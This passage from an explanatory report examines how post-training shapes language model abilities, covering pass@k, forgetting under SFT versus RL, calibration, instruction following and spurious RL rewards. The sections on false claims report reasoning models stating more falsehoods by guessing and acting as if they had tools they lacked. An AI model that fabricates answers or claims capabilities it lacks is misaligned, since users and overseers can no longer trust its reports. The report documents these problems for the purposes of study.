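or 62.5% when $p$ is a quarter. Choosing the most probable token gives a worse result. The most probable first token is the first bit, which begins every long answer and, by chance, half of the short ones. After that token, the probability of being in a long answer is

$$\frac{p}{p+\tfrac12(1-p)} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

This is above one half only if $p$ is above one third. Below that, the model stops after one token and is right half the time. The researchers found the same threshold in their experiments.

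RL raises the share of long answers because they are always right, while the guesses are right only half the time. If training keeps only the correct answers, the odds of a long answer double with each round. A starting share of 1% grows to 39% after six rounds, which is enough to pass the threshold. For a simplified model, Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the starting share of long answers, as long as the long examples are not exponentially rare.

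RL took the model from chance to perfect accuracy on this task, but a comparison at large k would show no benefit, because a model that only guesses already has a pass@10 of 99.9%. The theory assumes that the pretraining data already contains correct demonstrations of the long method, so RL did not create it. RL could also fail if it started too early, producing longer answers that were still wrong.

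### Choosing strategies and improving them

Real problems call for different methods, and a model has to choose among them. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, models learned to work forwards, backwards or both ways. In some puzzles, the model is given the starting number and has to find the result, so working forwards is natural. In the rest, it is given the result and has to find the starting number, so working backwards is easier. The table shows pass@1 on puzzles of 6 to 9 steps, which are longer than the 2-to-5-step puzzles used in SFT.

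| Training | Backward only: find the start | Backward only: find the result | Both methods: find the start | Both methods: find the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.9% | 11.9% | 27.1% | 64.3% |
| SFT, then RL on short puzzles | 25.6% | 10.1% | 32.2% | 91.5% |
| SFT, then RL on long puzzles | 96.0% | 11.6% | 94.1% | 97.1% |

At first, the model that could use both methods chose between them at random. Within about 40 steps of RL on long puzzles, it learned to match the method to the puzzle. RL also made the methods themselves more reliable. The backward-only model's score rose from 38.9% to 96.0% on the puzzles that suited its method. But it never learned to work forwards, and its score stayed near 12% on the others.

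The published scores suggest that better choice of method and better execution contributed roughly equally to the improvement, although Krishnamurthy and colleagues consider the choice of method the main source. If the model with both methods had always chosen the right one, but had been only as good at each as the single-method models were after SFT, it would have scored about 70% overall. Its actual score rose from 47% to 96%, so better choices account for about 23 points and better execution for about 26. This estimate is rough because the model may have been better or worse at each method than the single-method models were.

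Execution improved only when RL used harder puzzles. RL on short puzzles, like those used in SFT, made both single-method models slightly worse on long ones. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang et al., 2025) reports a related result. As Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe it, reasoning transfers to harder problems when the RL problems are slightly harder than those in pretraining. A study that trains only on familiar problems could therefore miss gains that RL can produce.

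### Combining skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has. That would be a new ability in an ordinary sense, even if each skill came from earlier training.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues made puzzles out of several parts, with the answer to one part feeding into the next, and ran RL on puzzles with three to five parts. RL improved performance a great deal if SFT had included two-part examples, but not at all if it hadn't, even though the model could already solve the separate parts.

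The two results may differ because the models behaved differently before RL, and RL can build on a rare behavior only if it sometimes occurs. Among the models in Qu's digit puzzles that had learned both operations separately, only the one that had already combined them a few times gained from RL.

DeepSeek's RL method gives such accidents a strong push. It compares each reward $r_i$ with the others in its group of answers to the same problem:

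$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

A positive $A_i$ makes the answer more probable. If eight of 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an $A_i$ of 1. If only one is correct, its $A_i$ is 3.9.

The amount of sampling still limits what RL can find, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues' conclusion that RL invents no new methods may not hold for much longer runs. Their models wrote at most about 256,000 answers during 1,000 steps. A method that turns up once in a million answers would probably never have appeared in that sample, but would have appeared about five times in R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers.

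This is also the best reason to take seriously the argument in *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) that prolonged RL expands what a model can reason about. Krishnamurthy and colleagues themselves say that new reasoning abilities appear to emerge from continued RL on challenging problems. Shen and colleagues report that in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), models suddenly learned to solve some problems during RL and failed completely on others. Olmo 3's improvement between 750 and 2,300 steps is weaker evidence, because those scores measure success on a single attempt and could come from more reliable use of old abilities. Test problems in the training data can also inflate the apparent effect of RL. Ettinger and colleagues say this contamination may even make spurious rewards work as well as true ones.

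### What happens to individual chess moves

Mathematics benchmarks usually record only whether the final answer is right. Researchers can examine Shen and colleagues' chess models in more detail by calculating the probability of every legal move before and after RL.

They first tested whether RL only sharpens the SFT model's preferences. Pure sharpening would raise every move's probability to the same power and rescale the results to add up to one:

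$$\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(a\mid s) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(a\mid s)^{\alpha}$$

Here $a$ is a move, $s$ is the position on the board, and $\alpha$ is greater than 1. With $\alpha = 2$, three moves with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would become 78%, 20% and 2%. Sharpening never changes the order of the moves, so a correct move that the model ranked last stays last. On average, RL sharpened the models' preferences, but the formula fitted only moderately well, and the amount of sharpening varied a lot between positions.

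The researchers then tracked how RL changed the probability of the correct move in each position. On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually already among the SFT model's three most probable moves, and RL raised its probability. On hard puzzles, RL more often lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. It also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred, leaving the correct one outside the top three.

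These opposite effects help explain why RL raised pass@1 much more than pass@16. The smallest models, with 20 million parameters, improved on pass@16, especially early in RL. The larger models' pass@16 scores stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly.

RL also led the models to consider more and better alternatives when searching, but not to look further ahead. Lines of more than five moves remained difficult.

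A move with a probability just below 5% is still possible to sample. At 4%, it turns up about once in 25 attempts. But the model is much less likely to find a full solution that takes several such moves. If a puzzle needs three correct moves and the model gives each a probability of 4%, it finds the whole solution about once in 15,600 attempts, and its pass@256 is under 2%. If RL raises the probability of each move to 60%, the model solves the puzzle on 22% of single attempts.

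A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so no experiment can prove that a base model could never have produced a solution. Much of the dispute is therefore about how likely the base model was to produce it. Yue and colleagues showed that ordinary repeated sampling from base models is enough to match RL-trained models on the benchmarks they used. The controlled experiments showed that RL can also teach a model to reliably complete tasks it almost never completed before, provided that it takes the right steps often enough to earn a reward. The new mathematical results from OpenAI's models in 2026 show that finished models can go beyond what people had already worked out. But outsiders can't sample the base models of those systems, so they can't measure how much of the ability was there before RL.

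## Which benchmark scores has post-training lowered, and why?

Post-training has lowered scores on reading comprehension, translation, following a user's requirements, and tasks that need varied answers. It has also made models overconfident and led some to state more falsehoods. Developers have reversed several of these declines, usually by training on the neglected skill, but overconfidence and the loss of variety persist in 2026.

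A model's score can fall even when the model has not lost knowledge. A drop has at least four possible causes, and researchers can test for each.

| Cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Training overwrote the knowledge | Look for the information in the model's internal activations, or see whether a little retraining restores the score |
| The model has the answer, but its format or a refusal hides it | Ask again in the format that the benchmark expects, or compare the probabilities of the answer options |
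| The model has become more or less willing to guess | Count right, wrong and declined answers separately |
| The model puts its probability on fewer answers | Compare its most probable answer with a large sample of its answers |

A fine-tuned model can stop using knowledge it still holds, so its outputs alone don't show whether that knowledge is lost. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) pretrained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences made without some of its rules. The models soon stopped showing the old behavior, but the internal representations behind it deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning.

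### Reading comprehension and translation

OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3 with SFT and RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. But RL on customers' prompts lowered scores on several public datasets, including SQuADv2 and DROP (questions about a passage), HellaSwag and a translation dataset. The researchers called this an alignment tax, and worried that a large drop would tempt developers to use more capable but less aligned models.

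Their remedy was to mix pretraining text into RL. They maximized

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining}}\left[\log\pi(x)\right]$$

The training objective adds the usual reward, with a KL penalty, to the pretraining loss with its sign reversed, so the model keeps training to predict general text while it learns to produce answers that raters prefer. Adding the pretraining term reduced the score drops on every dataset and raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's level, although SQuADv2, DROP and translation stayed below it. The whole RL stage, including the pretraining text, took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

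Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well than adding pretraining text. It cut the reward a lot and never fully restored the SQuADv2 or DROP scores, probably because the penalty measures change only on customers' prompts, while the pretraining text covers much more. Neither result shows whether the model had lost any ability to read. SQuADv2 expects a short phrase from the passage, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences could lose marks for style, and pretraining text might simply restore the habit of giving short answers.

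Post-training can still lower benchmark scores. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports eight runs of the same preference training, which used a form of DPO combined with SFT that was meant to preserve existing skills. Scores fell by 0.55 points on extracting information, 3.52 on writing JSON (a structured data format) and 30.16 on a routing task. The extraction result is probably noise, since across the eight runs 22 right answers became wrong and 15 wrong ones became right. On JSON, 45 right answers became wrong and no wrong ones became right, even though the training data included 171 relevant pairs. The average fall of about 11 points is not close to the fall on any of the three tasks.

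### Why RL usually forgets less than SFT

Training a model on a new task can make it worse at old ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting SFT and RL cause. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks such as MMLU, HellaSwag and HumanEval. The trade-off between learning the new task and keeping old skills depends on the training settings, so they trained dozens of versions and compared the best results from each method. As the model learned the new task, its scores on the unrelated benchmarks fell with SFT, most steeply after training on mathematics, but hardly changed with RL. They found the same difference in a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters.

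The researchers then looked for something that predicts forgetting under both methods. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, measured on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

A developer can calculate this without knowing which old skills are at risk.

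A controlled test of the idea used a small image classifier. The classifier first learned to label both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and then trained further on digits alone. In the digit task, any even label was correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one, so many different sets of answers were fully correct. RL rewarded any correct label, while SFT trained the network on one arbitrary choice of correct labels. Forgetting was measured as the drop in the score on clothing.

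An example with invented numbers shows why the two methods move the network different distances from its starting point. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the network gives 40% to "4", 10% to "2" and 50% to odd digits, and that "4" and "2" both count as correct. Training that keeps only correct answers and preserves their proportions gives 80% "4" and 20% "2", a divergence of 0.69 nats from the start. SFT on data that always has the label "2" gives 100% "2", a divergence of 2.30 nats, although both trained networks score 100%.

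More generally, let $p$ be the starting distribution, $q$ any distribution that gives only correct answers, and $p_c$ the starting distribution restricted to correct answers and rescaled. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_c)-\ln P(\text{correct})$$

The last term is the same for every $q$, so the divergence is smallest when $q=p_c$. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that an idealized form of RL converges to the perfect solution closest to the starting model, among those the model can represent. They call this tendency RL's Razor. SFT instead trains the model to match its examples, even when they are far from what the starting model would produce.

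In the classifier, forgetting followed a single curve for SFT and RL when plotted against the KL divergence, with an R² of 0.96. Measures of how far the parameters had moved tracked forgetting less closely, with R² values of 0.34 to 0.58. The researchers also calculated the set of correct labels closest to the network's starting behavior, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network did about as well as RL itself. Forgetting therefore depended more on which answers the model learned to give than on whether it was trained with SFT or RL.

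In another experiment, RL protected old skills because it trained on the model's own answers, not because it also learned from wrong answers. On the chemistry task, an RL method that ignored wrong answers caused about as little forgetting as one that penalized them. A method that penalized wrong answers from another model caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

The divergence that best predicted forgetting averages over the starting model's answers, while the proof concerns the reverse divergence, which averages over the trained model's answers. This difference hardly matters in the classifier, where the reverse divergence had an R² of 0.93. The fit was looser for language models, with an R² of 0.71, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

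Later work supports the claim that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, but gives weaker support to the explanation that this is due to smaller divergence. In *GFT* (2026), SFT on a specialized domain lowered scores on school arithmetic and on the science part of MMLU, while RL largely preserved them and produced a smaller divergence. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting across models, methods and datasets, so a linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a counterexample in which an RL-trained model kept more of its old skill than an SFT model despite a larger divergence. The RL model's old skill fell at first and then recovered during training, while the SFT model's declined with every pass through the data.

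SFT does not always cause more forgetting than RL. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the SFT version of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored higher on GPQA Diamond than the RL versions. The SFT version was trained on examples from a larger Qwen model, and the same examples caused much broader forgetting in Google's Gemma model. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' account, because the smaller Qwen model was probably already fairly likely to give the larger one's answers.

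### Replay and averaging

When SFT is necessary, developers can protect old skills by mixing old data into the new, which is called replay. A simplified argument shows why it works. Suppose that a model gives its old kind of answer with probability $b$ and a new kind with probability $1-b$, and that a share $\lambda$ of the training data is old. Training maximizes

$$\lambda\ln b+(1-\lambda)\ln(1-b)$$

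The best value is $b=\lambda$, so with no old data, the best fit gives the old behavior zero probability, even if the model could produce both behaviors perfectly. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves this for a model with two overlapping behaviors. Real models should need less replay than the formula suggests, because the prompt usually indicates which behavior fits.

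*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that replaying pretraining data during later training greatly reduced forgetting in both base and instruction-tuned models. A low learning rate also reduces forgetting but needs many more training steps. With replay, a high learning rate caused little forgetting. A developer who doesn't have the original pretraining data can use the model to generate similar text and replay that instead.

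Another remedy is to average the parameters from before and after fine-tuning. By the curvature formula given earlier, the damage from a small change grows roughly with the square of its size, so the averaged model would have about a quarter of the damage. If it also keeps at least half of the new skill, averaging is worthwhile. Large changes don't follow the formula closely, so the developer would still have to test several averages.

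### Following instructions

Training a model to reason can make it worse at meeting simple requirements. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* with MathIF, a benchmark of 420 mathematics problems with added demands that a program can check, such as using no commas or ending with a given phrase. The best of 23 reasoning models met every demand on only 50.7% of the problems.

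Fu and colleagues also trained four base models in several ways, because a low score alone doesn't show that training caused the failure. The table gives the results for one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent.

| Training | Met every demand | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.6 |
| SFT on long solutions | 7.9 | 23.1 |
| SFT, then RL | 7.6 | 32.8 |
| RL only | 10.5 | 28.4 |
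| RL only, with a small reward for format | 14.5 | 24.8 |

SFT roughly halved compliance in one base model, from 67 problems to 33. The other three base models complied on about 10% of problems before SFT, and none lost more than 2.1 points, or nine problems. Chance would typically move such a score by about 1.5 points, so the evidence for a large effect comes mostly from the first model.

Long reasoning seems to be part of the cause. Fu and colleagues ran RL on another small model with different limits on answer length. A limit of 1,000 tokens raised compliance from 17.1% to 19.0% but lowered the mathematics score from 36.1% to 28.7%. With a limit of 8,000, compliance fell to 14.3% and the mathematics score rose to 39.8%. They also found that repeating the demands at the end of Qwen3-32B's reasoning raised compliance from 43.8% to 59.3% without any training, though correct answers fell from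 70.0% to 63.8%. The model could evidently meet many demands that it normally missed. It may have missed them because thousands of tokens of reasoning separated them from the final answer.

Developers can reverse this fall in instruction following by rewarding compliance. Olmo 3's RL stage did this and improved both instruction following and mathematics. Reasoning training may still make models less compliant if the reward depends only on the final answer.

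### Exam scores and confidence

Post-training can leave average knowledge almost untouched while making a model's confidence much less reliable. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base model with the version after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of many exams. The averages were 73.7% and 74.0%. Individual results moved in both directions:

| Exam | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
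| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| GRE, quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| SAT, mathematics | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| SAT, writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |
| AP Art History | 72.5% | 66.2% |

These swings are smaller than they look. The SAT mathematics scores, for example, are consistent with 53 and 50 correct answers out of 58. The comparison also leaves out questions that need a written answer, on which OpenAI thought the finished model's ability to follow instructions would give it an advantage.

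A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-4 results among its evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF damage calibration even when accuracy improves. According to the paper, this problem continues because developers optimize accuracy and seldom measure calibration. The chat format may be one reason for the damage, since instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

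Rewarding right answers is enough to make a model overconfident. Suppose a model's first choice is right 70% of the time on a large group of similar questions, and its second choice is right 30% of the time. The table shows what happens as the model puts more probability on its first choice.

| Probability of first choice | Accuracy of sampled answers | Average loss on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
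| 70% | 58% | 0.61 |
| 85% | 64% | 0.68 |
| 99% | 70% | 1.39 |

Pretraining pushes a model towards good calibration because the loss is lowest when its probabilities match the actual frequencies. A reward for right answers pushes it towards 99% confidence, which raises accuracy by 12 points without adding knowledge but more than doubles the loss. If the overconfidence is this consistent, rescaling the probabilities can largely remove it.

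Rescaling would not fix every problem. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on different wordings of the same questions. The base model was already well calibrated on single wordings, while the chat version's answers depended more on how the question was worded. Averaging over several wordings can reveal that uncertainty, but it takes more computation.

### False claims

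OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that these two reasoning models made more false statements about people than their predecessor did on PersonQA, a set of questions about publicly known facts. The last two columns below are calculated from the two published figures, assuming both are shares of all questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
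| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 31 |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 26 |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | −12 |

The rate of false answers doubled from o1 to o3, but o3 also gave more right answers. Out of 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, giving 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. o1 was right on about 75% of the questions it answered, so the extra questions were probably ones on which it had been unsure. A greater willingness to guess would explain most of this difference, and OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall. The base models of o1 and o3 also had nearly equal losses, which makes a large difference in knowledge less likely. For o4-mini, OpenAI attributes the false answers to smaller models knowing less about the world.

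The scoring rule determines whether guessing looks like progress. Most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Under that rule, o3 beats o1 by 12 points, but it trails o1 by 5 if each wrong answer loses a point.

Experiments that change only how long a finished model thinks give cleaner evidence, because its parameters stay the same. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), researchers gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b more time to think on SimpleQA. Of its new false answers, 95.0% were to questions it had previously declined. With more time, Grok-3 mini stopped giving some false answers, but in 93.1% of those cases it declined the question instead of answering correctly.

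Faulty reasoning, as well as guessing, can lower scores. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1, and a Qwen model with its reasoning counterpart, QwQ. The reasoning models gave many more untruthful answers on three benchmarks. The researchers read the mistakes and traced most of them to wrong steps in the reasoning. They suspect that these steps go uncorrected when training rewards only the final answer.

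RL on mathematics can also affect unrelated behavior. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes experiments by Yin and colleagues on requests that models should have declined because they had no suitable tool. RL on GSM8K, which involves no tools, made models more likely to act as if they had one. Telling the model in the prompt to be careful helped only slightly. DPO reduced the problem but made the model less useful.

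Studies disagree about whether SFT followed by RL avoids the damage. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that one group found the full sequence reduces false claims, while SFT or RL alone increases them. Another group found that RL often increases false claims even after SFT.

An obvious remedy is to make admitting ignorance pay. Suppose that a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $w$. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, an answer is worth

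$$p-w(1-p)$$

on average, which is positive only if $p>w/(1+w)$. With $w=0$, the model should always guess. With $w=1$, it should answer when its chance is above 50%, and with $w=3$, above 75%. This works only if the model can estimate $p$, so damage to calibration makes the remedy less effective. *KnowRL* (2025) took a related approach, adding a check of facts to the RL reward, and reports fewer false claims from reasoning models.

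Leading models have improved since then. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, and the best models scored barely above 0 when Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced it. By about September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis's ranking with 44. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43, with 67% of its answers right and roughly 24% wrong. Astra scored slightly higher with fewer right answers, so it also gave fewer wrong ones. In a later ranking by Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, but Claude Fable 5.1's score had also risen by 3 points, so the test may have become slightly easier.

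The share of false answers can mislead on its own. In the September ranking, the model with the lowest rate, 1%, had only 1 billion parameters and presumably declined to answer nearly every question it didn't know.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, the rate on an internal hallucination benchmark falls from 12.2% to 4.2%, but this benchmark seems to test for false claims about what the model can do. All these comparisons are between finished models, so better base models, which store more facts, may account for much of the improvement.

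### Variety

Post-training has lowered scores on some tasks that need unpredictable answers. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) tested models on generating random numbers, playing games such as rock-paper-scissors, and creative writing. Base models consistently did better than their post-trained versions. The post-trained models picked the number 7 disproportionately often, became almost fully predictable in some game positions, and tended towards pleasant writing over original writing. Models with higher scores on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

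RL explains at least part of this loss. For the objective with a KL penalty, the best possible model gives each answer a probability of

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a model can open a story in ten equally probable ways, and the reward model rates one of them 0.1 higher than the rest. With $\beta=0.05$, the favored opening rises from 10% to 45%. With $\beta=0.01$, it exceeds 99.9%. A small preference among the raters can therefore nearly eliminate the other openings. A stronger penalty (a larger $\beta$) keeps more of them but also limits improvement on tasks where one answer is better. The same concentration can lower pass@k at large k.

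Post-training may do more than make answers more predictable. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) measured how well models predict people's behavior, using the models' loss on people's actual responses. Instruction-tuned and reasoning models did worse than their base models in almost every direct comparison, though the average effects were small, at 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. To test whether post-training only concentrates probability, the paper proposes checking how often a model's most probable answer matches people's choices. If concentration were the only change, that answer would stay the same, so it should match at least as often as before.

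Across generations of Qwen models, the base versions became better at predicting people, and their lead over the instruction-tuned versions grew.

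## How can the effect of pretraining be separated from the effect of post-training?

The cleanest method is to apply every post-training recipe to every base model and compare the results. Few developers pay for that many training runs, and outsiders can't do it with closed models, so researchers mostly use cheaper methods that hold one stage fixed or measure it alone. Several of these methods can make ability that was already in the base model look like an effect of post-training, or make a base model's training on the test's format look like knowledge.

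### The crossed experiment

Suppose a developer has two base models, A and B, and two post-training recipes. The scores are invented for illustration.

| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base A | 40 | 60 |
| Base B | 50 | 75 |

Moving from base A to base B adds 10 points under recipe 1 and 15 under recipe 2, so the average base effect is 12.5. Moving from recipe 1 to recipe 2 adds 20 points to A and 25 to B, an average recipe effect of 22.5. The two base effects differ by 5 points, which statisticians call the interaction:

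$$(75-60)-(50-40)=5$$

Now suppose the old product was base A with recipe 1, the new one is base B with recipe 2, and the score has risen by 35 points. If the developer changes the base first, the base accounts for 10 points and the recipe for 25. If the developer changes the recipe first, the base accounts for 15 and the recipe for 20. Both accounts are correct, because 5 of the points appear only when base B and recipe 2 are combined. Splitting those 5 points equally gives 12.5 for the base and 22.5 for the recipe, but an equal split is only a convention. The base's share of the improvement is anywhere from 29% to 43%.

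Whether there is an interaction depends on the scale. Recipe 2 multiplies both models' scores by 1.5, so it helps them equally in proportional terms, but it removes a third of A's errors and half of B's.

Noise makes the interaction harder to measure than the average effects. If repeated runs of each combination typically differ from their average by 1.5 points, the estimated interaction has a typical error of 3 points because it combines four scores. The developer would need four runs of each combination to halve that error. The developer also needs to tune each recipe for each base model, since the best fine-tuning learning rate can change with the length of pretraining.

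### Tests on the base model alone

The most direct measure of pretraining is bits per byte on new text. The researcher collects text published after every compared model's training data ends and runs each base model on it. Ivanov did this for the 19 open-weight models in the regression described earlier, using nine datasets grouped into three mixtures. Losses on single datasets did not always correlate as strongly as losses on the mixtures, so averaging over several kinds of text is safer. The method requires access to the base model, and it can't show how much a given post-training recipe will add.

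Few-shot tests are closer to the final task. Solved examples in the prompt let the base model copy the expected format, and the researcher compares its score with the finished model's. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested four small base models both this way and in the chat format meant for finished models. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Benchmark | Base models, chat format | Base models, few-shot | Developers' finished models |
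|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 71.5 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 36.2 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 85.0 |
| Weighted average of seven benchmarks | 7.5 | 18.1 | 51.1 |

Changing the prompt, without any training, closes about a quarter of the gap between base and finished models. GPQA questions have four options, so a score of 8.5% means the base models often failed to give a valid answer. On GSM8K, the standard prompt already includes ten solved examples, so much of the rise to 45.0% probably comes from dropping the chat format.

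A low few-shot score can mean that the prompt failed to bring out an ability that a little training would. On function calling, examples in the prompt hardly helped, but an AI agent given ten hours on a single chip fine-tuned the same base models to an average of 75.9%.

Another method, described earlier, compares the base model's pass@k at a large k with the finished model's pass@1. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treated pass@16 as a plausible upper limit on what a model could do before RL. For generated arithmetic problems, where the reward measured closeness to the right number, it used the best reward among 16 answers instead. After RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B exceeded that limit, but Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did not.

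Pass@k rises with k, so exceeding the base model's pass@16 is weak evidence of a new ability. Developers may eventually be able to forecast the base model's pass@k. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, propose methods, including one based on pretraining compute, for predicting an expensive model's pass@k from cheaper models.

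### One fine-tuning recipe for every base model

Another way to compare base models is to give them all the same fine-tuning first. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found that this can remove almost all of newer models' advantage. They compared 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, from before and after November 2023. Around then, developers began to report practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining or choosing the pretraining mix by its benchmark results. The researchers call this training on the test task. Unlike contamination, it does not require the model to have seen any test questions, only to have practised the same kind of task.

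They modelled accuracy as

$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r$$

where $C$ is pretraining compute, $r$ is the score from guessing, and $c_e$ is the point on the log-compute scale where scores begin to rise. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal compute.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model for three passes over the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. As a check, they tried to reproduce the newer models' advantage by giving some older models one pass of this fine-tuning and comparing them with the untouched versions. The table gives the leads in percentage points.

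| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer over older models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same models after identical fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with one pass of fine-tuning over those without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| Both of these groups after further identical fine-tuning | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Newer models' lead on MMLU came largely from the format. MMLU lists the options and asks the model to pick one. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities that models gave to the text of each answer, the lead fell to 0.8 points. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag normally use answer probabilities, and newer models had almost no lead on them. Rewriting these tests in MMLU's format gave newer models a lead of 11 to 12 points. Memorised questions can't easily explain these changes, because the questions were the same in both formats.

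After the adjustment, the fitted curve accounted for 99% of the variation in MMLU scores and 96% in GSM8K scores. The large differences that remained between base models after identical fine-tuning therefore came mainly from the amount of compute used to train them.

Identical fine-tuning can also erase real differences. If a newer model learned sound mathematical methods during pretraining, 600,000 mathematics problems may teach the same methods to an older one. The equal scores show that the newer models' advantage can be reproduced with little training, but a user who does no fine-tuning still benefits from it. The fine-tuned models are specialized, so their ranking may not hold for general assistants.

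### Random rewards and memorised problems

The same training can work in different ways on different models. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) came close to a full crossed experiment, with ten models and five rewards for RL on mathematics. The table shows how much each reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
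|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often before RL | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss, whatever the answer | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding Qwen's answers at random, regardless of whether they were right, produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Random and wrong-answer rewards almost never helped the Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. A researcher who tested a new reward only on Qwen could easily credit the reward with an improvement that depended on Qwen's pretraining.

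Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain from random rewards to Qwen's habit of writing Python code while reasoning, although it could not run the code. Before RL, 65% of Qwen's answers contained code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%, which gives an overall score of 49.4%. If the share with code rose to 90% and both accuracies stayed the same, the score would be 57.6%, a gain of about 8 points. Even if every answer contained code, the score would rise by at most 11.5 points, so something else must explain roughly half of the gain from random rewards.

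A later version of *Spurious Rewards* explains how random rewards can change a model in a consistent direction. The RL method limits how far one update can move a token's probability, usually to within 20% of its old value. With random rewards, the average push on the probability is zero inside this band and back towards the band outside it. For a token that starts at 50%, the band runs from 40% to 60%, and the pushes from the two sides roughly balance. For a token at 85%, the upper edge would be 102%, which no probability can reach, so only the upward push remains, and habits that are already very likely become more likely.

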